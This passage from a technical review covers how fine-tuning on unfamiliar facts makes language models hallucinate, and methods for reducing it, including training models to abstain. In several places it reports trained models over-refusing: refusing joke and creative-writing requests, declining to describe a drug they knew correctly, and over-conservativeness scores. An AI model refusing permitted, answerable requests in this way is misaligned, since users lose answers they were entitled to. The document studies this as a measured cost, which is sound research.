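| Lowest combined loss | 25% | 15% | 60% |

The model now ranks Greece first, so it has learned the fact. But it still ranks Italy above Spain, and training stops changing Bergadena's scores much earlier. Because those scores change less, Milan's scores also change less. The actual experiments applied a temperature to the probabilities before comparing them, so the numbers would differ somewhat.

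After 50 passes, the small Qwen model trained with self-distillation had learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, only about one percentage point less than with ordinary tuning. Its accuracy on held-out facts was 90.8%, compared with 78.0% under ordinary tuning. In the larger models, accuracy on held-out facts stayed near 95%.

Methods that restrict how the weights change helped much less than self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA adapters, weight decay and two penalties for moving away from earlier weights. The best of these reached 83.4% on the held-out facts. A penalty on the weights treats two changes of the same size much alike, even if only one of them alters the model's answer about Milan, whereas self-distillation directly limits how much the answers change.

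A further test supports this explanation. Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. With 76 random tokens, the model forgot as much as it did in ordinary tuning. The penalty apparently works by preserving the relative probabilities of the plausible answers, such as other countries.

The timing of the saved copy also matters. A copy saved before any tuning had not learned the question format, and using it as the teacher slowed learning and gave the lowest held-out accuracy. Later copies had already begun to forget.

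### Results on Alpaca

Both remedies also helped on ordinary instruction data, though this evidence is weaker. In their Alpaca experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model for five passes with each method, without having to sort the examples by what the model knew. A larger model then compared the Qwen model's responses to 200 instructions with reference responses.

| Training | Preferred to the reference, after four passes | Held-out facts, after five passes |
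|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation's advantage over ordinary tuning on held-out facts amounts to 13 of 229 questions. The two methods differ in preference by no more than repeated evaluations of the same base model do.

Ordinary tuning reached 86.9% on the held-out facts after the third pass, higher than the final score of either remedy, then fell to 80.3% after the fourth. A developer who stopped after three passes would have avoided the damage without either remedy. The remedies mainly make the result depend less on stopping at the right time.

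### Paying less attention to the name

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that tuning could also damage old facts by making a model rely less on the name in a question. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about the name or give a common occupation such as "actor". Training on little-known facts rewards giving the common answer.

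They proved this for a network with one attention layer and a prompt of two tokens, one for the name and one for the type of question. In that network, a fact's salience $S$ measures how strongly the name alone points to the correct answer. The network answers wrongly once its attention to the name falls to $c/S$, where $c$ is a constant. If $c = 1$, the network gets a fact with salience 10 wrong once attention to the name drops to 10%, but it gets a fact with salience 2 wrong at 50%.

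A training step shifts attention towards whichever token does more to produce the correct answer. For a well-known fact, this is usually the person's name. For a little-known fact, it may be the question-type token, which at least suggests a common answer. That token is the same no matter who the question is about, so each such step lowers attention to the name in all questions of that type.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with questions about countries, sports and occupations. To encourage guessing, they kept only training questions with the most common answers, which were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They split these questions into a half about popular facts and a half about obscure ones, tuned a model on each half, and tested both models on questions with other answers. The model trained on popular facts got 44.5% right and attended more to names, while the model trained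 on obscure facts got 37.4% right. The two did about equally well on the most popular test facts, but the gap widened as the test included less popular ones, which the salience threshold predicts.

Tuning can cause this damage even when the facts aren't completely new. In a simulation with artificial data, every tuning fact had appeared in pretraining, but tuning on popular facts gave accuracy about 10% higher than tuning on rare ones. More pretraining narrowed the difference.

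Dang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They measured how strongly the model attended to a person's name just before it began its answer. As the share of unknown facts about one attribute in the training data rose, the model attended less to names and made more errors about people it had already learned about. Finishing the training with known facts restored both attention to names and accuracy. Accuracy on an attribute recovered substantially even when the final examples didn't cover it, which is further evidence that the model had kept the facts.

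But lower attention to names is not the whole cause. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' outputs, the model made fewer errors on real-world questions even though its attention to names fell further. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training only the feed-forward layers, with the attention weights frozen, caused the full damage. The damage evidently doesn't require changes to the attention weights, although attention can still shift because its inputs change.

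Random identifiers are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. They were as unfamiliar to the model as the city-like names, and the questions had the same wording. If unfamiliar facts lowered attention to every name in such questions, the identifiers should have done similar damage.

The two theories may describe different parts of the process. Ghosal and colleagues' network treats all names as equally unrelated, so similar names can't interfere with each other. Kaplan and colleagues' memory has no attention, so attention can't shift from the name to the question. Both effects could occur in a real model.

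### New answers in unrelated contexts

A single surprising text can also change a model's answers to questions about other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. They wrote 1,320 texts, each containing one of 12 keywords such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician", and inserted each text separately into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data.

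One text claimed that people associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model also suggested vermilion as a color for polluted water, sand and human skin. The researchers measured priming by how much the keyword's probability rose in such contexts:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid T)}\right]$$

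$T$ stands for the start of a sentence on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". A high score doesn't always mean a wrong answer, since a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a ratio of 100.

Priming was strong if, before training, the model gave the keyword in the new text a probability below about 0.1%, and weak if the probability was higher. This pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. Priming also occurred across themes, for example from a text about colors to a question about jobs, but it was much weaker.

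Interference would explain why priming is strongest within a theme, since the model probably represents questions about the colors of sand and water in similar ways. It would also be consistent with the results of Pletenev and colleagues, where one group of adapters answered "Alençon" thousands of times. But Sun and colleagues could not find the mechanism behind priming. Priming increased with memorization of the text in PaLM 2, as one would expect if the same weight changes caused both, but not in Gemma or Llama.

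Two methods reduced priming while the model still memorized the text. The first adds intermediate explanations that make the keyword less surprising, and it lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. The second discards the largest 8% of the weight changes, and it lowered the score by a median of 96% in PaLM 2. The researchers don't know why the model still memorizes the text without those changes.

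### Errors on unknown facts

Kaplan and colleagues' argument for interference applies only to errors on known facts, because the base model could answer all of their held-out questions. A model trained on random identifiers might keep nearly all its knowledge of real cities and still make up a birthplace for every person absent from its training data.

This does not rule out the imitation argument for unknown facts. Every training example in the controlled experiments contained an answer, including those in the control set of known facts. If such examples teach a model to always answer, every tuned model in the comparison could have learned that habit without scoring lower on the held-out facts.

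The remedies are also unlikely to remove that habit. Training only the attention layers still teaches the model a question-and-answer format where every question gets an answer. The self-distillation teacher has already trained on such examples, so penalizing the model for moving away from the teacher's outputs would tend to preserve the habit.

### Can interference explain damage to other kinds of fact?

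Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy by up to 6 points on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. We don't know whether interference caused this drop, because Kaplan and colleagues used only one kind of fact, which country a place is in, for both their invented and held-out facts.

Their explanation could extend to other kinds of question. Company names presumably resemble place names less than place names resemble each other, so losses should be smaller on questions about companies, as Gekhman and colleagues found. But learning that Bergadena is in Greece mainly raises the score of "Greece", which a model is unlikely to give as an answer when asked who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues' training data also included other kinds of fact, such as people's spouses, and learning those could make the wrong person's name more likely.

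Dang and colleagues' results suggest that shared wording also spreads the damage. They trained a model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number. Then they tested it on variants of those questions that asked about known people and required the same kind of fact. The table gives the average drop in performance compared with training on known people.

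| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Performance fell far more on questions that changed the meaning but kept most of the wording, such as whether the birth year is even, than on paraphrases of the original question. Similar names can't explain the difference, because all of these questions were about people. The model might instead be paying less attention to names, which could explain the difference if it learns to do this in response to particular wording.

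A direct test would be to train one model on city-like names and another on random identifiers, then ask both who founded various companies. If only the city-like names caused errors, then interference between names probably extends across kinds of fact. If both caused equal damage, a shift in attention or a general habit of guessing would be a more likely explanation.

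## Matching the tuning data to what the model knows

A developer can also shrink the knowledge gap before tuning starts by changing the tuning data so that it contains only factual claims the base model already knows. Most methods for doing this lead to fewer false claims, but the tuned model often says less. In a comparison of several methods, the largest gain in accuracy came mostly from the model refusing to write about people it knew little about.

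### Training on the model's own answers

One way to keep facts the base model doesn't know out of the tuning data is to have the model write the answers itself. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first tried this with biographies of 500 people. Llama 2 7B wrote one set from memory and another with retrieved documents in its prompt. On a separate group of 183 people, adding the documents raised the share of correct claims from 39.1% to 55.4%.

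Training on the better-informed biographies nevertheless produced a slightly less accurate model, with 35.7% of its claims correct, compared with 37.9% for a model tuned on the biographies written from memory. Preference tuning widened the difference. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when the preferred biography in each training pair was written with documents and the other from memory. It rose to 41.6% when both were written from memory and the more accurate one was preferred.

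General instruction data also include requests that need no facts, so FLAME replaces only some of the answers:

1. A tuned model judges whether each instruction calls for a factual answer. A brief history of coffee does, but a story about a pig that goes to the Moon does not.
2. If the instruction needs no facts, the human answer stays.
3. If it does, the base model sees five similar instructions with their human answers, then writes ten answers of its own to replace the human one.

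Lin and colleagues applied this to 3,200 Open Assistant instructions and tuned Llama 2 70B on the result. The table shows how the models did on biographies.

| Source of the training answers | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning, five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Humans | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| The base model, for every instruction | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5% |
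| FLAME's mixture | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |

FLAME removed about a quarter of the false claims and few of the correct ones. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated its answers to general instructions about as good as those of the model tuned on human answers. On a second set of factual instructions, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 41.4%, but on a third it stayed at about 54%. The full method adds a preference stage that rewards factual accuracy separately. After both stages, 47.9% of the biography claims were correct, compared with 42.3% after the standard versions of both stages.

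The weakness of this approach is that a model's own answers can include guesses. If the base model guesses that Oberlehner was born in Vienna, FLAME trains it to say "Vienna". The example teaches the model no new fact, but it still states a guess as if it were known.

### Rewriting answers claim by claim

UNIT, the method of Wu and colleagues, keeps the human answer but removes uncertain claims. It scores every claim by claim-conditioned probability, drops the most uncertain quarter, and has a language model write a new answer from the rest. Suppose an answer about Paris mentions that it is the capital of France, the Eiffel Tower and the population. If only the population claim is uncertain for the base model, the new answer leaves it out. If every claim is uncertain, the new answer is just an apology.

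The researchers tested this on LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers in fields such as finance and biomedicine. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the original answers, 50.2% of its biography claims were correct, compared with 70.5% when it was trained on the shortened ones. Qwen2.5 14B improved less, from 49.6% to 54.4%. Adding more original answers made the Llama model less accurate, while adding more shortened ones made it more accurate.

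The biographies also became less informative. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore whether the claims were true, compared them with biographies from a model tuned on LIMA. Each model's score was its share of wins plus half its share of ties. The score fell from 15.6% to 10.0% for the Llama model and from 47.5% to 39.7% for the Qwen model. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from leaving out the details that are hardest to get right.

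Becker and colleagues developed two further methods. Recall Rewrite also starts from the human answer, but GPT-5 mini deletes the claims that the base model can't consistently recall when questioned about them, changing the rest of the text as little as possible. For 302 of the 3,467 answers, GPT-5 mini judged that too little remained and substituted a one-sentence refusal. The median answer among the rest kept 97% of its length.

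Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's answer, as FLAME does, and has the model expand it. Another model then checks each claim against Wikipedia, and a rewriter writes a new answer from the supported claims or refuses if there are too few.

One Open Assistant example shows how the methods differ. A user quotes a verse and asks which song it comes from and who wrote it. The human answer correctly names "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, written by John Lennon. Asked about the verse ten times, Qwen3-4B-Base attributed it to "Beautiful Day" by U2 every time.

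| Method | What happens | Answer used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | The human answer stays | "Dear Prudence", by John Lennon |
| FLAME | The base model writes the answer | "Beautiful Day", by U2 |
| Evidence Rewrite | Wikipedia does not support the base model's answer | A refusal |
| Recall Rewrite | The base model fails to recall the song and its writer | A refusal |

The last row is the actual result. The FLAME and Evidence Rewrite rows assume that the base model would repeat its usual answer. The base model had learned that "Dear Prudence" is a Beatles song, but that fact alone doesn't answer the question.

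Here FLAME would train the model on a false answer, while ordinary tuning would train it on a correct answer that it doesn't know. The false answer isn't necessarily worse for the rest of the model's knowledge, since Ren and colleagues' models did better after training on their own wrong answers than after training on correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

Recall Rewrite also removes useful information. For example, it deleted the correct figure for the share of dark matter, which the base model had got wrong every time, and kept only the definition.

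Some of the refusals were plain mistakes. The rewriter refused in seven cases where it had no claim to remove, including a logic puzzle about whether someone had eaten pizza. Another refusal replaced the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" The tuned model then refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

### Filtering examples and softening the loss

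NOVA, from Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, keeps or drops whole examples. The base model writes several answers to each instruction, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. NOVA then scores the example:

$$F_{\text{familiarity}} = \frac{F_{\text{res}}}{F_{\text{ins}}}$$

$F_{\text{res}}$ is the share of the model's answers in the group that match the written answer. $F_{\text{ins}}$ uses the model's internal states to measure how widely the answers are spread. Suppose the model answers "Vienna" six times, "Salzburg" three times and "Steyr" once. If the written answer is "Steyr", $F_{\text{res}}$ is 0.1. If the written answer were "Vienna", $F_{\text{res}}$ would be 0.6 even if "Vienna" were wrong, so NOVA can favor a false answer that the model often gives.

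Choosing examples by familiarity alone reduced hallucinations but made the model worse at following instructions. Si and colleagues therefore average each example's familiarity rank with a rank for quality. Tuning on the top 5% of Alpaca raised the accuracy of biographies from 42.4% to 50.3%.

Nearly six of the eight points came from cutting the dataset to a small, well-chosen part, and perhaps two from familiarity. Three other filters, which also kept 5% of the data but ignored what the model knew, reached between 47.9% and 48.2%. NOVA had a clearer advantage on a set of questions about objects and concepts, where it scored 87.6%, compared with 82.9% to 84.9% for the other filters and 83.1% for the full dataset.

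A developer can also keep all the text and train less hard on the doubtful parts. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, mark the tokens that state facts and give each sentence a risk score. A sentence that depends on an earlier one inherits that sentence's risk if it is higher. The training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{comp}}, \qquad L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t \alpha_t \log(1 - p_t)$$

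Here $p_t$ is the probability of the written token, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens that state facts, and $\alpha_t$ is the risk. The ordinary loss pushes $p_t$ up, while the added term pushes it down. If both terms average over the same number of tokens, they balance at a $p_t$ of about 95% when $\lambda = 0.1$ and the risk is 0.5.

The added penalty applies only if the written token is the model's first choice and would still be after its probability shrinks in proportion to the risk. Suppose the model gives "Steyr" a probability of 60% and "Vienna" 30%. With a risk of 0.2, "Steyr" would shrink to 48% and "Vienna" would grow to 39%, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.5, "Steyr" would shrink to 30% and "Vienna" would overtake it, so the penalty does not apply.

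PRISM therefore doesn't stop a model from learning an unknown fact. If the base model gives "Steyr" only 5%, the ordinary loss raises that probability as usual, and the penalty can start only once "Steyr" has become the first choice. The risk scores also measure how well supported a sentence is, not whether the base model knows it.

The average score on three factual tests rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3 4B, 2.8 for Qwen3 8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. In these tests, the models received retrieved passages or a reference text. The results are weak evidence about parametric knowledge, because a model can do well by using that text.

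### Comparing the methods on one model

Becker and colleagues tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the same Open Assistant data with each of the four methods that replace or rewrite answers. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The number of false claims in the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims (approximate) | Share supported |
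|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but it cut their number in half and refused to write about half of the people. UNIT removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the supported ones, so it may well be the better choice for a developer who wants informative answers.

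Training the same base model on the far larger Tülu 3 dataset did not solve the problem, as the model got only 34.4% of its claims right.

The paper also reports FActScore, an average over the 500 people that counts a refusal as 100% supported. On this measure, Recall Rewrite raised the score from 34.1 to 76.4. The 252 refusals contribute 50.4 points on their own, and the 248 biographies that the model wrote must average about 52% to supply the rest:

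$$\frac{252 \times 100 + 248 \times 52.4}{500} \approx 76.4$$

If refusals counted as zero, Recall Rewrite would score about 26 and ordinary tuning about 33. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score under the paper's rule, so the large increase comes mainly from how the paper scores refusals.

The share of supported claims excludes refusals, but it can also rise when a model avoids difficult subjects. Becker and colleagues report that on the 248 people both models wrote about, ordinary tuning produced 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, so about 48.5% were true. Recall Rewrite produced 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims, or about 56%. The gain on these people is therefore about 8 points. The other 12 points of the rise from 36.0% to 56.2% come from leaving out people about whom the ordinary model was mostly wrong.

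Recall Rewrite mainly prevented errors on facts the model didn't know. Ordinary tuning produced biographies for 248 of the 252 people the model refused to write about after Recall Rewrite. In 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true, and only one, about the Brazilian president Lula da Silva, was mostly right. But Recall Rewrite also made the model say less about the people it did write about, and some of what it left out was true.

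Much of this behavior depends on the 302 refusals in the training data. When the researchers reduced them to 100, the model refused for only 66 people, and the share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's 45.1%. The model also made about 2,000 fewer supported claims than UNIT. With refusals in the training data fixed at 100, stricter rules for keeping a claim still helped, and the strictest raised the share to 49.8%.

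In descriptions of 500 other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page, Recall Rewrite also raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2%, while refusals rose from 2 to 55. These refusals were less accurate. For example, the model refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although all 21 claims in the ordinary model's answer were correct. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, with 120 refusals.

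None of the four methods harmed general abilities much. The average score on tests of coding, math, instruction following and common misconceptions was 69.8% after ordinary tuning and between 68.2% and 69.4% with the four methods.

### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods also change the length, wording and number of answers, so the comparison doesn't show that unknown claims cause false claims. Becker and colleagues therefore built three versions of the data from the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that depended on stored knowledge, the base model knew all in the first version, half in the second and none in the third. Claims about opinions or the context of the prompt stayed in all three.

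| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Refused biographies | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

The model trained only on known claims was clearly the most accurate, but accuracy barely differed between the models trained on 50% and 0% known claims. If every unknown claim did the same amount of harm, the 50% model's accuracy would have been about halfway between those of the other two.

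The original Open Assistant answers fall in a range the experiment didn't cover, because this model knows roughly four-fifths of their knowledge-dependent claims. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm the unknown fifth does, or whether removing half of it would be worthwhile.

The first version may stand out because the model could learn from its data to answer when it knew the facts and to refuse when it didn't. All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained on known claims refused often. In the other two versions, many ordinary answers also contained unknown claims, so a lack of knowledge no longer distinguished refusals from answers. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they placed "I don't know" without regard to what the model knew.

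If this explanation is right, part of the accuracy gain again comes from avoiding obscure people. Accuracy also depends on more than the share of known claims. The model trained without any known claims reached 39.1%, while the model trained on the original answers, which were longer and had no added refusals, reached 36.0%.

### Why FLAME helped in one study and not in another

FLAME raised the accuracy of biographies by almost five points in its own paper, but lowered it by two points in the comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base. Neither paper tests what caused the difference. The most likely cause is the size of the base model, because a weaker model puts more false claims into the training answers it generates.

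Other results fit this explanation. FLAME's gain came from a model with 70 billion parameters, while the comparison used one with 4 billion. In a third test, with Llama 3 8B, accuracy was also slightly lower with FLAME than with ordinary tuning. Evidence Rewrite, which starts from the same kind of answers but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, did much better than FLAME on the small Qwen model. Even without the step that expands the answers, it reached 37.8%, compared with 34.0% for FLAME.

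Lin and colleagues also sampled ten answers for each factual instruction, while Becker and colleagues used one. Ten answers to the same question may disagree on a fact that the model is guessing, and training on them would make the model less certain of any one guess. FLAME's original results were also uneven, with no gain from the tuning stage on one of its three factual tests. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same version of FLAME on small and large models from one family.

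### Teaching the facts first

The methods described so far remove unknown facts from the data. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prereq-Tune, which instead teaches the model those facts before tuning. The method uses two LoRA adapters.

The first adapter learns the facts through continued pretraining on short statements, each in several wordings. The researchers then freeze it and train a second adapter on the actual task. When training ends, they remove the first adapter and keep the second:

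$$\text{during tuning: } \theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}} \qquad \text{in use: } \theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the base model. In the organ builder example, the first adapter would learn that Oberlehner was born in Steyr. When the second adapter trains on the question about his birthplace, "Steyr" already has a high probability. The second adapter can lower the loss by learning to retrieve the answer, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the birthplace itself or the habit of guessing.

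The researchers strengthened this effect with invented people. For each person, they made several knowledge adapters containing different facts. One might contain only a birth year and another only a birthplace. The task adapter had to produce the biography that matched the knowledge adapter in place, so memorizing one answer would not work.

They compared methods on Llama 3 8B, training a separate model for each task.

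| Training | Biography claims correct | Claims per biography | Medical claims correct | Short factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Only facts or subjects the model probably knows | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| FLAME | 30.3% | 18.2 | 67.9% | – |
| Invented data, no facts taught first | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

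The invented data made biographies much worse when used alone, but gave the best results when the model learned the facts first. Prereq-Tune's biographies were shorter than those from ordinary tuning, but multiplying the averages gives roughly 7 correct claims per biography for both methods, with about 9 false claims for Prereq-Tune and 14 for ordinary tuning. Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the training biographies, and Prereq-Tune was more accurate at each length they compared. On short factual questions, where they mixed real and invented data, the gain was only 1.5 points.

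Two further tests support the idea that the task adapter learns to retrieve facts. In one, the researchers made two new knowledge adapters with conflicting facts about invented people. For example, one described Mira Telka as an astrophysicist and the other as an architect. The model's answers matched whichever knowledge adapter was in use about 95% of the time, although the task adapter had never trained with either one.

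The other test measured how well the model answered questions about invented facts from the training data after the knowledge adapter was removed. It answered 4% correctly, the same as a model that had never seen those facts. A model tuned directly on them answered 58% correctly. The task adapter had therefore learned almost none of the facts, which is necessary for the method to train on invented people safely.

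A developer could instead add the missing facts permanently by continuing pretraining on them, but this would run into the difficulties of adding facts, including damage to facts the model already knew. Prereq-Tune avoids most of these difficulties because the added facts only need to last until tuning ends. However, its experiments cover single tasks, and a general tuning set would require a much larger collection of statements.

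### Answers from larger models

The knowledge gap matters most to developers who train small models on the output of large ones. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, small models gave more wrong answers when trained on a large model's output than when trained on a small model's output.

The larger model's wording is probably not the cause. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the training biographies without changing their facts, accuracy rose slightly, from 32.7% to 34.8%.

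Answer length may be part of the problem. Si and colleagues tuned the same model on Alpaca's original answers and on a version with answers from GPT-4. When the two tuned models wrote biographies, about 42% of the claims were correct in both cases, but the model tuned on GPT-4's answers made 32 claims per biography instead of 17. It therefore made almost twice as many false claims, roughly 19 per biography instead of 10.

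Meta tried to avoid the mismatch when it trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adopts the principle that tuning should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add knowledge. Meta's researchers took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write questions about them, and sampled its answers. Llama 3 then judged the answers against the passages. If the model kept giving informative but wrong answers to a question, the researchers trained it to refuse that question.

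Alibaba has not released the tuning data or intermediate versions of the newer Qwen 3 Instruct, so outsiders can't check how well the data matched the base model's knowledge. In Becker and colleagues' biography test, the 4-billion-parameter version refused requests about 243 people, almost as many as Recall Rewrite did, but made 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many as Recall Rewrite. Better-matched data could explain this, but so could a larger tuning set or the later training stages.

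The Tencent researchers who developed PRISM trained on roughly 266,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger than any model they tuned. PRISM estimates the risk of each claim but leaves the text unchanged. The Allen Institute for AI has published the Olmo 3 base models and their tuning data, so other researchers could measure, claim by claim, the gap between what the data states and what the base models know.

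## Training a model to say it does not know

A model tuned only on facts it knows still has to respond when a user asks about one it doesn't. A developer can add "I don't know" to the tuning data as the response to questions the model can't answer, or let the model answer and penalize its mistakes. Both methods can reduce invented answers, but the model usually also withholds some correct ones.

### Labels from the model's own answers

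*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic method. The researchers had a base model answer every question in a training set once, then sorted the questions by whether the answer was right. One version keeps the correct answer to every question and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The other replaces the correct answer with an admission of ignorance wherever the model was wrong.

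Training the model to answer "Steyr. I am unsure" still trains it on a birthplace it doesn't know, which can make it less accurate on facts it already knows. Replacing the answer with a statement that it doesn't know avoids that risk but teaches the model nothing about Oberlehner.

Zhang's team tested the replacement version on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. They trained LLaMA 7B on questions from about half of its subject areas. The shares below are calculated from the accuracy and answer rates in the paper.

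| Test questions | Tuning | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same areas as in training | Ordinary | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Same areas as in training | Replaced answers | 37.9% | 6.2% | 55.9% |
| New areas | Ordinary | 43.4% | 56.6% | 0% |
| New areas | Replaced answers | 19.5% | 8.6% | 71.9% |

In the familiar areas, the model gave 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 26 fewer right ones. Much of the loss of right answers probably came from the labels. The base model had answered only 37.8% of these test questions correctly, far fewer than the same model answered after ordinary tuning. If the training questions were similar, the model could have answered many of those labeled unknown after some practice with the format.

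Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, relied less on a single attempt. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and built the training data in several ways:

- "Absolute" counts a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, and trains on a right answer. All other questions get an apology.
- "Confidence" uses the same labels but starts each known answer with a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident".
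- "Multisample" turns all ten answers into training examples, with an apology in place of each wrong one.

Suppose a model gets a question right three times out of ten. Absolute trains it to answer. Multisample trains it on three right answers and seven apologies for not knowing, so a model that always picks its most probable response should decline. The accuracy threshold for answering is about 10% under Absolute and roughly 50% under Multisample.

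The researchers compared each tuned model with the original using two scores. The prudence score is the share of questions the tuned model declined, out of those neither model answered correctly. The over-conservativeness score is the share it declined out of those the original model had answered correctly.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know", no tuning | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
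| Correct answers to all questions | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The accuracy figures flatter the cautious models slightly, because a response counts as correct if it apologizes and gives the right answer anyway.

Relabeling also seems to help the model retain facts it already knew, as it did when Gekhman and colleagues replaced unknown answers. On 1,000 questions that the original model had answered correctly, the model tuned on the correct answer to every training question scored 87.7%, while the models trained to abstain scored about 96%. Yang and colleagues estimate that the model could hardly have known roughly a quarter of the correct answers in the training data.

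### Why each model needs its own labels

By the imitation argument, "I don't know" labels made for one model will teach a model that knows more to withhold facts and a model that knows less to guess. Kang and colleagues' model abstained selectively only when the labels matched what it knew.

Labels borrowed from another model would still have some use, because models tend to find the same questions hard. When Zhang and colleagues gave their sorted questions to GPT-3.5, in 13 of 15 comparisons its answers varied more on the questions that the smaller models had got wrong. But the labels would be wrong for the questions where the two models differ.

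Labels can also go out of date for the same model, since tuning and adding retrieval both change which facts it can produce. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends *R-Tuning*'s method to models that read retrieved documents. The training target is a refusal only if the model and its documents together don't provide the answer.

A variant of R-Tuning makes labels without needing the correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the entropy of its answers measures how much they vary:

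$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $j$. If ten attempts give "Vienna" six times, "Salzburg" three times and "Linz" once, the entropy is about 0.90, while ten identical answers give zero. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the "unsure" label. In 8 of 12 comparisons, this labeling method ranked right answers above wrong ones better than labeling by correctness did.

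However, a model can be consistently wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base gave the same wrong figure for dark matter all ten times, and this method would have labeled the question "sure". The method also labels exactly half of the questions "unsure", regardless of how many the model can answer correctly.

### How refusals spread to known facts

Abstention becomes less accurate in new subject areas. In the areas used for training, the LLaMA 7B model with replaced answers declined about 16% of the questions that its base model had answered correctly, compared with about 49% in new areas. For the 13B version, the rate rose from 17% to 40%.

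Yang's team saw a smaller effect. On a different set of factual questions, over-conservativeness rose from 15.9% to 24.4% with Multisample but stayed at about 10% with Absolute. However, with Absolute the model declined only 34% of questions about scientific papers from 2023, which it could not have learned about in training, compared with 86% with Multisample.

Zhang's team call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. As evidence, they report that their 7-billion-parameter model refused 97% of questions with false premises, such as why mice can catch cats, and 99% of questions about invented concepts, such as the lifespan of the "Leogoteo". But these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

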